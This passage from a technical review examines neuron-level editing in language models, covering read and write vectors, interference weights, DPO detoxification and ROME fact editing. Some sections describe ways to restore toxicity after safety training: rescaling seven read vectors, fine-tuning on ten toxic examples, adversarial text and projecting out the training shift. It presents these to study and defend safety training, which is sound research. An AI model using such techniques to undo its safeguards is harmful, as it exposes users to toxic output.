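If a neuron has several meanings, one option is to split up its weights. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which does this without running the model on any text. It searches for directions that stay close to a neuron's weight vector but have a more concentrated vocabulary projection, with a few tokens scoring far above or below the rest. After finding one direction, it masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per vector. The researchers then erased single directions from the weights of 100 random neurons in each of two layers, in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

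The read-side experiment erased a direction from a neuron's gate vector. Each of the neuron's 1,000 strongest inputs was assigned to the direction it matched best. Erasing that direction cut the neuron's activation to nearly zero, while erasing a different one left it close to its original value. The drop partly follows from how the inputs were assigned, because an input's best-matching direction contributes more to the gate than any other. The small effect of the other erasures is more informative, since it means that the neuron's triggers were largely separable.

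On the write side, the researchers erased a direction from a neuron's write vector and decoded what remained. To decode it, they inserted the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat each item it is given, then counted the tokens the model produced. Tokens belonging to the erased direction became 87% to 90% less frequent. When the researchers erased a different direction from the same neuron, those tokens became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation between cases.

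As in the worked example, a read edit to a real neuron can remove one trigger, while a write edit can remove one concept. But the read test measured activations and the write test decoded a single vector, so neither measured how the edited neuron changes the model's ordinary output.

### Neurons that write what they read

Unlike the neuron in the worked example, many neurons in trained models write to a direction they also read, which makes read-side and write-side edits to them harder to tell apart.

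Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models. They classified each neuron by the cosine of its write vector $w$ with its linear input vector $u$ and with its gate vector $g$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

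| Class | Cosine of $u$ and $w$ | Cosine of $g$ and $w$, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Near 0 |
| Proportional change | Near 0 | Above 0.5 |
| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | Near 0 |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron subtracts some of the direction it detects. The conditional forms do the same, but only when the gate also detects something else. For instance, a neuron might strengthen "review" only when the text calls for a verb. In a proportional change neuron, the gate detects the direction that the neuron writes, and the linear input determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that it doesn't read.

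The sign of the gate's cosine doesn't matter because flipping both $u$ and $w$ reverses it without changing what the neuron does.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models shifted from enrichment towards depletion with depth, as the median cosine of $u$ and $w$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related facts and attributes to a concept, and that the later ones remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next word. They had not yet tested this with ablations.

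The cosines were almost never close to 1 or −1, so even an enrichment neuron adds something new. It might read "Ireland" and write a mixture of "Ireland" and "Dublin". The class boundary at 0.5 is a convention, and many neurons just inside the orthogonal-output class still have cosines well above or below zero.

In most neurons, the gate and linear input vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet they often represented the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, if $g = (1,0)$, $u = (0,1)$ and the concept lies in the direction $(1,1)$, each read vector has a cosine of about 0.7 with the concept, and the neuron activates strongly only when both coordinates are positive. A read edit on such a neuron may have to cover both vectors. If a developer erases the concept from $u$ alone, the concept still opens the gate, and the neuron then writes in proportion to whatever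 else $u$ reads.

A neuron's class also doesn't determine what it does on every input. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen because they looked easy to interpret. The enrichment neuron behaved as expected, promoting "review" where the model was already leaning towards that word. The depletion neuron, which concerned the word "again", sometimes strengthened that word instead of weakening it. This happened when "again" was a plausible but weak candidate. The gate's input was then slightly negative, so Swish was slightly negative too, which reversed the sign of the neuron's output.

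### How read and write edits differ by class

Gerstner and Schütze did not edit these neurons, so the following results are inferences from the class definitions. In this example, the first coordinate of the stream represents a concept that earlier components have already written, and the input is (2, 0). Holding the gate at 1 simplifies the activation to $u \cdot x$. Each neuron has $u = (1,0)$, so its activation is 2.

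| Neuron | Stream with no edit | First coordinate erased from $u$ | First coordinate erased from $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, $w = (0.5, 0)$ | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Depletion, $w = (-0.5, 0)$ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Orthogonal output, $w = (0, 0.5)$ | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

For the enrichment neuron, the two edits give the same result because either one silences it. The concept stays in the stream at the level that earlier components gave it, but this neuron no longer amplifies it.

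For the depletion neuron, both edits make the concept stronger. If the first coordinate represents an insult, the intact neuron halves it, and erasing the insult from either side of the neuron stops the halving. The vocabulary projection may not show this to the developer. A depletion neuron with $u = (-1,0)$ and $w = (0.5,0)$ behaves identically to the one in the table, but insults would appear at the top of its token list. Someone who chose neurons by their top tokens could then disable one that suppresses insults.

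For the orthogonal-output neuron, erasing a coordinate from the read vector has a different effect from erasing it from the write vector. Erasing the first coordinate from the write vector does nothing, because the neuron never wrote there. Erasing either the first coordinate from the read vector or the second from the write vector stops the neuron from writing to the second coordinate. After the read edit, though, the neuron can still respond to any other triggers it has, while the write edit removes its output to the second coordinate for every trigger.

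Real neurons usually fall between these cases. Suppose an enrichment neuron has read vector $u = (1,0)$ and write vector $w = (0.7, 0.71)$, which have a cosine of about 0.7. On the same input it adds (1.4, 1.42). If the first coordinate is erased from the write vector, the neuron adds (0, 1.42), so it still adds "Dublin" but no longer adds "Ireland". If the first coordinate is erased from the read vector instead, the neuron adds neither.

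### Erase and preserve neurons

Ungated models show the same overlap between reading and writing, but in a different pattern. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023), an MIT master's thesis, compared every write vector in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J with every read vector. For most layers, the write vectors lined up best with read vectors in the same layer, often those of the same neuron. Kearney had expected them to line up best with the read vectors of the next few layers.

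Kearney called neurons that write along their own read direction "preserve" neurons and those that write against it "erase" neurons. The proposed explanation is that the residual stream has limited capacity, so erase neurons free up a direction once the information stored there is no longer needed, while preserve neurons protect a direction from the noise that other neurons add.

To check this, Kearney recorded a few neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 on ordinary text. When an erase neuron was active, the values along its read direction were less spread out and closer to zero. After Kearney removed the neuron, the MLP's output along that direction tracked the original value much more closely. Removing a preserve neuron had the opposite effect. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only a few neurons in a single layer, so they don't establish what such neurons do throughout a model.

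*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026), a larger study, supports the finding about weights. Oh, Ahn and Yu trained ungated models of 29 million to 405 million parameters. For each neuron, they compared the write vector with the average direction the neuron responds to on sample text, accounting for normalisation and the slope of the activation function. In the largest models, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons per layer with the strongest pairing, the share was 98.5%.

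In the ungated models, opposed neurons dominate the early layers, and neurons that amplify what they read first appear around the middle of the network. Gerstner and Schütze found nearly the reverse order in gated models, and they note that earlier studies of GPT-2 also disagree with their results. Researchers should therefore not assume that a rule about which layers amplify a concept and which suppress it in GPT-2 also holds in Llama.

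Oh and colleagues also question whether "erase" is the right word. They classified every neuron in their three largest models by what its output does. About seven in ten wrote against their own read direction, had little effect on the next word, and changed what neurons in later layers received. These neurons may therefore send a signal to later layers as well as clear space. The paper leaves open why training produces so many opposed pairs.

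One neuron in twelve clearly moved the scores for the next word, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the network. The cut-off was a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, and a lower cut-off would have counted more neurons. Even so, a vocabulary projection describes the main effect of only a small minority of neurons in these models. The main effect of the others depends on which later neurons read their output.

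Another experiment, by Oh and colleagues, bears on whether edits last. Partway through training, they shuffled the write vectors so that each read vector had a different partner, then continued training. Each write vector turned towards the one originally paired with its new read vector, while the read vectors barely moved. When they shuffled the read vectors instead, the write vectors again accounted for most of the adjustment. The recovery was incomplete. After three of the four shuffles, the write vectors stopped at a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the originals, although the model's prediction error had returned to normal.

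This suggests that further training could undo a write edit more easily than a read edit. But the researchers shuffled whole vectors in small models and resumed ordinary pretraining. Erasing one direction from a finished model and then fine-tuning it on a narrow task might give a different result.

### Virtual weights and interference

To find out which later neurons read a neuron's output, researchers take the dot product of its write vector with each later read vector, which they call a virtual weight. Two layers with 4,096 ungated neurons apiece have nearly 17 million virtual weights between them.

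A gated neuron has two virtual weights for each writer, one per read vector. Ahmad and colleagues compare these weights with those of randomly chosen neurons, because any two vectors overlap a little by chance.

A direct test shows that such a connection can carry a signal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added a vector to the stream at layer 8, along the read vector of one layer-10 neuron. That neuron's write vector promotes the word "around". The neuron's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and "around" rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among possible next words. With the neuron ablated, the same addition moved the word only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90% of the effect passed through that neuron. The average over 12 neurons was 86%. When the direction came from the neuron's recorded activations instead of its read vector, the figure was 55%.

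But the researchers supplied the signal in this test, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the connection on ordinary text. Two components can have a large virtual weight between them and never be active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how common this is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

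There are too many connections to vary independently when they all pass through 256 dimensions. Setting some of them to useful values forces others to take values that nothing in the training data required. Turner and colleagues call the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

In the clearest example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Usually it has almost no effect, because other paths give "utions" a very low score.

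To separate useful weights from interference, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. The size of a virtual weight did not reliably predict either measure. For "IN", the median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness was one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Both helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size.

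Some large weights were still useful. A feature for Chinese text had large virtual weights to the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these were among its most helpful. A large virtual weight may therefore be interference, but determining whether it is requires a measurement on real text. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. The weights with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful.

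These results come from a tiny model with no normalisation, and the measurements require much more computation at larger scales. But large models also have the underlying problem of too many connections for the width of the residual stream. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

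Interference matters for editing because, as Turner and colleagues point out, each virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, so no edit to the original parameters removes only that weight. To cut one connection, a developer has to change the read vector or the write vector, and either change will disturb other connections.

For example, take a later neuron with read vector $r = (1, 0.5)$ and two earlier neurons with write vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both virtual weights are 1. Erasing the direction of $w_1$ from the read vector leaves (0, 0.5). This cuts the connection to the first writer to 0, but it also weakens the later neuron's connection to the second writer, from 1 to 0.4. Erasing the direction of $r$ from $w_1$ instead leaves (0.2, −0.4). This cuts the first connection to 0 and keeps the second at 1, but it changes what other neurons receive from the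 first writer. A neuron that reads along (1, 0), for instance, now receives 0.2 from it instead of 1.

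## Toxic neurons in GPT-2 before and after preference training

In GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, some neurons make swear words and insults more likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, located these neurons and trained the model to be less toxic. The neurons then fired less, though their weights had barely changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. Later work on the same model and three larger ones supports part of this account, but suggests that the quieter neurons explain only a minority of the drop in toxicity.

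### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict whether a comment was toxic from GPT-2's internal vectors. They ran about 560,000 comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through the model and averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment to get the probe's input. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers kept the 128 write vectors in the model with the highest cosine similarity to that direction.

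The closest match belonged to neuron 770 in layer 19. Its vocabulary projection had swear words at the top, along with "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To test whether these directions affect the output, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out very toxic text. An automated classifier scored the continuations. Subtracting neuron 770's write vector lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

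This is steering, since the researchers subtracted the same vector whether or not neuron 770 had fired. The result shows that the model writes less toxic text when the final stream contains less of this direction. It doesn't show how much of the direction came from neuron 770.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For a prompt $p$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a dispreferred one $y_-$, the loss is

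$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid p)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains more probability than the other, relative to the frozen copy. Nothing in it refers to weights or activations, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities will do.

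Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated both continuations in each pair, the preferred one normally and the dispreferred one while they used the probe to push it towards toxic text. They had used the same probe to select the toxic neurons, which should make those neurons more likely to matter. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose to 23.3.

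Every set of weights in the trained model, including the read and write vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. Lee and colleagues suggest that the comparison with the frozen copy discourages large changes. They also used a very low learning rate (0.000001), which would keep the weights close to their starting values under many training objectives.

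### How small changes quieten a neuron

After DPO, the toxic neurons had lower average activations on the same prompts. Since their read vectors were almost the same, their input must have changed. Lee and colleagues found that the residual stream entering the MLP in layer 19 had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region where neuron 770 fires.

For example, a toxic neuron with read vector (1, 0), no bias, and a GELU activation function has an activation of about 2 on the input (2, 0). If training shifts the residual stream by (−2.5, 0), the dot product becomes −0.5 and the activation is about −0.15, so the neuron no longer promotes insults. But a stronger trigger, such as (4, 0), still gives an activation of 1.4 after the same shift.

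To find where the shift came from, Lee and colleagues compared its direction with the change in each write vector in the earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction. The researchers explain this with GELU, which gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation and so reverses the direction of what they write. If a write vector moves by 0.001 against the shift and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the change adds 0.0001 in the direction of the shift, and 50,000 such neurons add 5.

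This route would not exist with ReLU. It also depends on the earlier neurons staying inactive, because when one of them fires, its altered write vector pushes the residual stream back towards the toxic region.

On this account, DPO makes a read-side intervention on the toxic neurons through write-side changes to earlier neurons. The evidence for the read-side effect is direct, because the researchers measured the shift and the lower activations. The claim that the write-side changes cause this effect rests on the directions of the weight changes. A stronger test would be to restore the old write vectors in the earlier layers and check whether the shift disappears.

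### Scaling seven read vectors

To show that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose write vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their read vectors by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above the original model's 0.453. Perplexity stayed at 23.3.

Their explanation is that longer read vectors enlarge the regions in which the toxic neurons fire, so the shifted stream passes through them again. But they define a neuron's region as the set of inputs $x$ for which $f(r \cdot x) > 0$, with no bias. Multiplying $r$ by ten can't change the sign of $r \cdot x$, so under this definition the region stays the same. In the example above, scaling changes the shifted input's dot product with the read vector from −0.5 to −5, and the neuron still does not fire.

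The result could instead come from larger activations on inputs that DPO left inside the region. An input with a dot product of 0.5 gives an activation of 0.35 before scaling and 5 after, more than 14 times as much.

It could also come from the biases of GPT-2's neurons, which the formula omits. As in the worked neuron, scaling the read vector alone makes a negative bias easier to overcome, so the region grows, whereas with a positive bias it shrinks. Without knowing the seven neurons' biases, one can't tell how much this contributed.

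Multiplying the write vectors by ten would distinguish between the two explanations, because it leaves the regions unchanged. Duan, Yin and colleagues ran an equivalent test on GPT-2 medium without DPO in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025). They multiplied the activations of toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity rose quickly as they included more neurons. Larger activations can therefore raise toxicity on their own, but how much they contribute in the DPO model remains unknown.

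Perplexity stayed at the level of the DPO model and did not return to the original 21.7, which suggests that scaling overrode the effect of DPO training but left the rest of its changes in place.

The test also doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering these neurons' activations. A neuron can produce toxic text when amplified but contribute little at its normal strength. When Duan and colleagues suppressed toxic neurons in the original GPT-2, toxicity fell by less than 0.08 from a baseline of 0.480, and suppressing more of them sometimes raised it again.

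### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. The 2025 revision covers GPT-2 medium and three larger models with gated neurons. The researchers trained each model with DPO on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs. Then, in the original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this patch should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

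| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

These scores come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' figures. Elsewhere, the paper gives Mistral's toxicity after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the share to about 18%. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to deactivating toxic neurons.

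Yang and colleagues found lower shares when they used a stricter definition of a toxic neuron, which required a toxic word among the neuron's top ten tokens. Patching only these neurons gave a share of 20% in GPT-2 and 2% or less in the other models. GPT-2 had 59 such neurons, and Gemma had three.

The patch only approximates DPO, because it holds each neuron at a constant value, whereas after DPO the neuron still responds to the text. Later layers may also compensate for the change. But the first account could be right about Llama and Gemma only if these two factors hid most of the effect.

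### Small changes across all neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron writes along the probe direction before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = (a_i w_i - a_i' w_i') \cdot \hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probe direction scaled to length one, and the primes mark values after DPO. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons in each model had a positive value, and the others wrote more toxicity than before. The net reduction is therefore the difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase.

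Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with a positive value into four groups. A toxic write vector points along the probe direction, and an anti-toxic one points away from it. Some anti-toxic vectors project to swear words when multiplied by −1.

| Write vector | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Writes less of the toxic vector | 6.9% | 25.4% |
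| Toxic | Negative | Subtracts more of the toxic vector | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Writes more of the anti-toxic vector | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Subtracts less of the anti-toxic vector | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only toxic neurons with positive activations. In GPT-2, patching all of these roughly 4,000 neurons lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407, about 41% of DPO's effect. Also patching the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.216, close to DPO's 0.210. In Llama, patching the roughly 60,000 toxic neurons with positive activations achieved only 3% of DPO's effect.

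Patching all four groups reduced toxicity below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral, but left it slightly above that level in Llama and Gemma. The patch also lowered GPT-2's F1 score, which measures word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, from 0.193 to 0.170, compared with 0.195 under DPO.

The four groups are a limited finding, because they cover every combination of two signs, so any neuron with a positive $\Delta_i$ must fall into one of them. The direction of each group's change also follows from the definition. Since the write vectors barely moved, a toxic neuron could reduce its contribution only through a lower activation, and an anti-toxic neuron only through a higher one.

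Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe (0.004 or less in every model), and they describe the changes as largely random. But the patching results show that most of the reduction comes from very many neurons that each contribute little.

GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to newer models. In GPT-2, 87% of neurons had a negative average activation, compared with about half in the three gated models. Since gated neurons can also have large negative activations, the explanation based on many slightly negative neurons fits GPT-2 better than it fits Llama.

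Whether a neuron counts as toxic depends on which toxicity direction is used. Yang and colleagues extracted three such directions from GPT-2, roughly corresponding to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of write vectors pointed along at least one of these directions and against another.

### Imitating DPO by editing activations

If many small changes are enough, a developer may not need to train the model. Yang and colleagues tested this by sorting neurons into the same four combinations of signs, without using information from the DPO model. They then changed activations by 1% in whichever direction lowers toxicity. For example, they multiplied a toxic neuron's activation by 0.99 if it was positive and by 1.01 if it was negative.

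The edit covered 55% of the neurons, chosen by alignment with the probe. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all lower than after DPO. In Llama it was 0.241, the same as after DPO. Perplexity was lower than after DPO in all four models, but F1 was also lower. In Llama, F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

Changing 50% of the neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than changing 55% of them by 1%. In Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 and 0.125, respectively. This result is hard to explain, because if the effect came simply from adding up small changes, the larger edit should have worked better.

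The method also differs from DPO in that all of its edits push against toxicity, while nearly half of DPO's changes push towards it. The experiment shows that coordinated small edits can match DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO's own changes are coordinated.

A developer who fixed each neuron's group in advance could make this edit by scaling the write weights instead of the activations, and would not have to reapply it every time the model runs.

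### What remains of the first account

Three of Lee and colleagues' findings hold up. GPT-2 has neurons that promote toxic words, DPO barely changes their write vectors, and amplifying these neurons makes the trained model toxic again. Yang and colleagues found the same stability in their four models, where write vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The claim that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons does not hold up.

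A shift in the stream away from the toxic direction can also lower toxicity without involving those neurons, by directly reducing the scores of toxic words at the unembedding. Lee and colleagues' subtraction must have worked this way, because they applied it after the layers that contain the most toxic neurons. DPO's small weight changes may both quiet the toxic neurons and reduce these scores directly, and the patching results suggest that quieting the neurons contributes less.

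This can still fairly be called bypassing, but of a broader kind. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capability as thinly masked and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose it. They did not test this by disrupting other parts of the network.

### Whether other training removes the capability

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for bypassing in models trained to forget knowledge rather than avoid toxicity. They used DPO or a gradient-based method to train Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time, and measured how far the next-word scores returned to their original values. A recovery score of 1 means a full return.

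Restoring the original write vectors gave a score below 0.001 in every layer, while restoring the original MLP activations in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. With those activations restored, the trained write vectors produced most of the original output, so training can't have erased the knowledge from them.

The test is less informative about where training made its changes. A late activation depends on every earlier layer, so copying it from the original model also copies their effects. If the changes are spread across the network, as they are in the toxicity case, restoring five layers of write vectors would undo only a fraction of them.

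Newer preference methods also seem to keep most of what the original model represents. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with five alternatives, including PPO and GRPO, on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six methods preserved a majority of the original model's features. But they trained only the attention matrices, so the neurons' read and write vectors could not change. They also used general preference data and ran no causal tests. Their results are consistent with bypassing but don't establish that it happens in safety training.

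*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) proposes REPO, a method designed to remove the capability. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. During training, a small classifier predicts from the final layer's stream whether each token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. The model learns to make the two kinds of token indistinguishable to the classifier, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model.

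The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back. They fine-tuned the trained models on ten toxic examples, searched for adversarial text that would restore the original model's internal states, and projected out the average shift that training had caused in the residual stream.

| Attack | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
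| Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial text | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| Average shift projected out | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

The original toxicity was 0.513 in GPT-2 and 0.486 in Gemma. REPO did better than DPO in every comparison, and by a very large margin against adversarial text in GPT-2. REPO also changed the activations of the most toxic neurons more than DPO did.

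But REPO did not fully remove the capability, since ten examples brought some toxicity back in both models. In GPT-2, projecting out the average shift left the REPO model about as toxic as the DPO model, so part of REPO's protection was also an offset that an attacker could cancel. In Gemma, the same attack hardly affected either method. How easily someone can undo DPO therefore depends heavily on the model and the attack.

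Duan and colleagues tried a write-side edit. They compared MLP outputs on toxic and harmless text, collected the directions most associated with swear words, and projected them out of the MLP output matrices. In GPT-2 medium, removing four of 1,024 dimensions reduced toxicity from 0.480 to 0.208. Removing random directions had little effect.

Duan and colleagues' DPO model scored 0.363, but they trained it on only 2,000 pairs, so the comparison probably understates what DPO can do. The edit raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29.7 to 32.3. The choice of layers mattered more in Mistral, where perplexity was 9.7 when the edit started at layer 3 and 231.7 when it started at layer 2. They reported toxicity on standard prompts but not whether fine-tuning could restore it.

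### A quiet neuron with its write vector intact

An edit that suppresses a trigger works only on inputs where it keeps the neuron inactive. A stronger trigger can still activate the neuron, as the input (4, 0) did in the example, and the unchanged write vector then has its full effect. The developer would have to anticipate every such input, including ones that an attacker has searched for.

How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. Someone with the weights can rescale seven read vectors in a few lines of code, but users who can only send prompts have to find text that pushes the residual stream back into the toxic region. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, suppression may be enough when it meets the practical requirement. That is easier to defend for a model behind a company's interface than for one whose weights anyone can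 download.

Deleting the write vectors of the seven neurons would stop that attack but do little to reduce toxicity in general. GPT-2 has at least 52 other neurons with a toxic word among their top ten tokens, and an attacker could scale those instead. Many more neurons write a little along the same direction. A write-side edit therefore has to remove the direction in every layer where it matters, which also removes anything along it that the model uses for harmless text.

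## Changing a stored fact

Changing a fact requires a narrower edit than reducing toxicity. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, an edit has to change what the model writes about the Space Needle without affecting what it writes about any other Seattle landmark. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes only an MLP's output matrix, but how much this changes the MLP's output depends on which neurons the input activates.

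Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it completed correctly, then added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored internal vectors to their original values and measured how much of the probability came back. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

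### The rank-one update

To insert a fact into the output matrix $W$, ROME needs an address and the content to store there, which Meng and colleagues call the "key" and the "value".

The address $k_*$ is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier text affects these activations, so Meng and colleagues average them over about 50 short random prefixes.

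The content $v_*$ is the vector that the layer should output at that token. To find it, the method replaces the layer's output with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the subject as the same kind of thing.

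The update then follows from a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the activation lists for facts already in the layer, and the columns of $V$ the outputs that go with them. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best fit to these pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should still fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but it must satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ to enforce this condition gives

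$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into the condition gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the activations, which measures how strongly neurons fire and which ones fire together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The overall scale of $C$ cancels out.

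For any activation list $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

For each neuron, this is purely a write-side edit. It adds $\Lambda$, scaled by entry $i$ of $C^{-1}k_*$, to the write vector of neuron $i$.

The edit works like adding a unit to the layer. This unit applies a read vector, $C^{-1}k_*$, to the layer's activations rather than to the residual stream, and writes $\Lambda$. The choice of $k_*$ therefore determines which inputs trigger the unit, as in a read-side edit, but the edit can only separate inputs that the existing neurons already respond to differently. The unit has no threshold, so it also responds to partial matches in proportion to their overlap with the read vector.

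### Leakage to other facts

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $C$ is the identity matrix, and an edit changes the Space Needle's stored location from Seattle to Paris. The edited fact has the address $k_* = (1, 0)$, and a fact about another Seattle landmark activates the neurons at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of these two vectors is 0.6, so the edit shifts the layer's output for the other landmark 60% as far as it shifts the output for the Space Needle.

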